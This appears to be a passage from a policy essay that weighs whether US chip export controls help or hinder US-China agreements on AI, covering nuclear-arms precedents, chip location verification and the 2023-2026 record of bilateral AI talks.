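Supporters of controls say that a chip lead would help bring about an agreement, by which they can mean either a trade or pressure. In a trade, Washington would sell China chips in return for limits on dangerous AI. The argument for pressure is that if China expects to lose a race, it should prefer a deal that stops it. Amodei, who opposes selling powerful chips to China, has pressure in mind when he hopes that the United States will negotiate from a position of strength.

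A trade would work only if the Chinese government wanted the chips badly enough and believed that the United States would deliver them. Chinese companies want them, but the government would sign the agreement, and in 2026 it let companies take only a small fraction of the H200s that the United States had approved. It might value Nvidia's newest chips more, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Trump from offering those for at least 18 months. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from advancing further in AI. China will concede less for American chips as it becomes better able to manage without them.

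Triolo proposes a smaller version of the trade. He thinks loosening controls on hardware used to run finished models, such as the H20, is one of the steps that would build confidence for talks on AGI. The Trump administration did loosen controls on the H20 and then the H200, but it wanted revenue and market share in return rather than limits on AI.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some discouraging evidence about whether pressure brings cooperation. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The SALT talks, which Amodei takes as his model, began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range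 missiles.

These cases suggest that a country that is behind may see an offer to freeze the competition as a way to keep it behind, though two cases prove little and Stalin's Soviet Union differed from Xi's China. Pressure would work better if the leader offered to share what it gains, or if the follower came to fear the technology itself more than it feared the leader. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which do not depend on who has more chips, might create that fear.

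### Whether chip tracking could verify an agreement

An agreement to limit AI training would need human inspectors or automated monitoring. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, so the two sides could start by counting chips and checking where they are.

Location checks can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded question to the chip, which answers with a signature that only that chip can produce, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an answer that takes 10 milliseconds to come back proves that the chip is at most

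300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away.

Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, but it cannot pick out a particular building.

The Chip Security Act would create demand for such features, and Nvidia has already announced tracking software for some foreign customers. Engineers would learn what works, and companies would get used to proving where their chips are. Enforcement against smuggling would also help, because a count of chips is unreliable if tens of thousands are missing from the records.

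A treaty would also have to cover Huawei's chips and those in American data centres, and inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

A tracking law that one country imposes may also make the other distrust the technology. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, it mentioned calls by American legislators for tracking features in exported chips. Chinese officials had come to see the equipment as a way to spy on them, and they would probably demand different hardware, or a share in designing it, before accepting it as proof. Controls could supply some of the engineering an agreement would need, but they may make China less willing to accept the resulting technology.

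### Talks while the controls were in force

The United States and China have talked about AI repeatedly since the controls began. In October 2023, the United States tightened the controls. About two weeks later, both countries joined more than two dozen others at Bletchley Park in England in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In mid-November, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

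Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. By China's account, its delegation protested there about American restrictions on its AI industry, so the controls did cause friction. The Biden administration did not hold a second round. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, Washington announced more controls, on chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need.

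The Cairo Review says that US policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime. But in its account of Bletchley, Triolo writes that countries made much progress over 18 months, setting up safety institutes and starting to test advanced models, all while the controls were in force. When the process faltered at the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States did not. American reluctance to regulate was a more obvious cause than Chinese anger about chips.

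In early 2026 the prospects for US-China cooperation on AI looked poor. That spring Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials," Transformer reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." In July Beijing denounced the chip bills in Congress. As late as August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discussed how far apart the two countries had moved.

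American and Chinese negotiators resumed talks within weeks, discussing AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. A few days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

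Bessent described the plan in November to a committee that promotes relations between the two countries. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". In the account of the speech in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he says that the dialogue has been established. He does not say there that the exchange due by November has taken place, and he does not mention chips. Nine days later he told Americans that their chip restrictions were about right.

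Trump and Xi expected to meet again on 18 and 19 November at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. The US government evidently saw no need to hold back a new control for the meeting.

This record refutes the strongest forms of both arguments, that chip controls make talks impossible and that hostile rhetoric does. Bessent went from hostile rhetoric to talks in a few months. Critics can accept this and still claim that the two countries would have agreed on more, or sooner, if the United States had not been restricting China's chips and talking about dominance. Nobody can observe that alternative. Talks can also continue because the two countries need each other, even while trust declines.

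The talks also do not show that the controls helped. Both governments had other reasons to meet in 2026, including a trade dispute, China's hold on rare earths and a summer of alarming AI incidents. The United States had also relaxed its limits on the H20 and H200 before the talks began. A supporter of controls can argue that China came because it lacked chips, but Triolo could attribute its participation to the United States having started to offer them.

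The talks are also a poor test because of what they cover. A warning channel helps both sides and requires neither to give anything up, so they could agree on it with little trust and no leverage. An agreement to limit training would require each government to give up something valuable and to believe the other's reports, so the controls and the people who campaign for them could have a much larger effect on it. The two governments have not announced any negotiation about such a limit.
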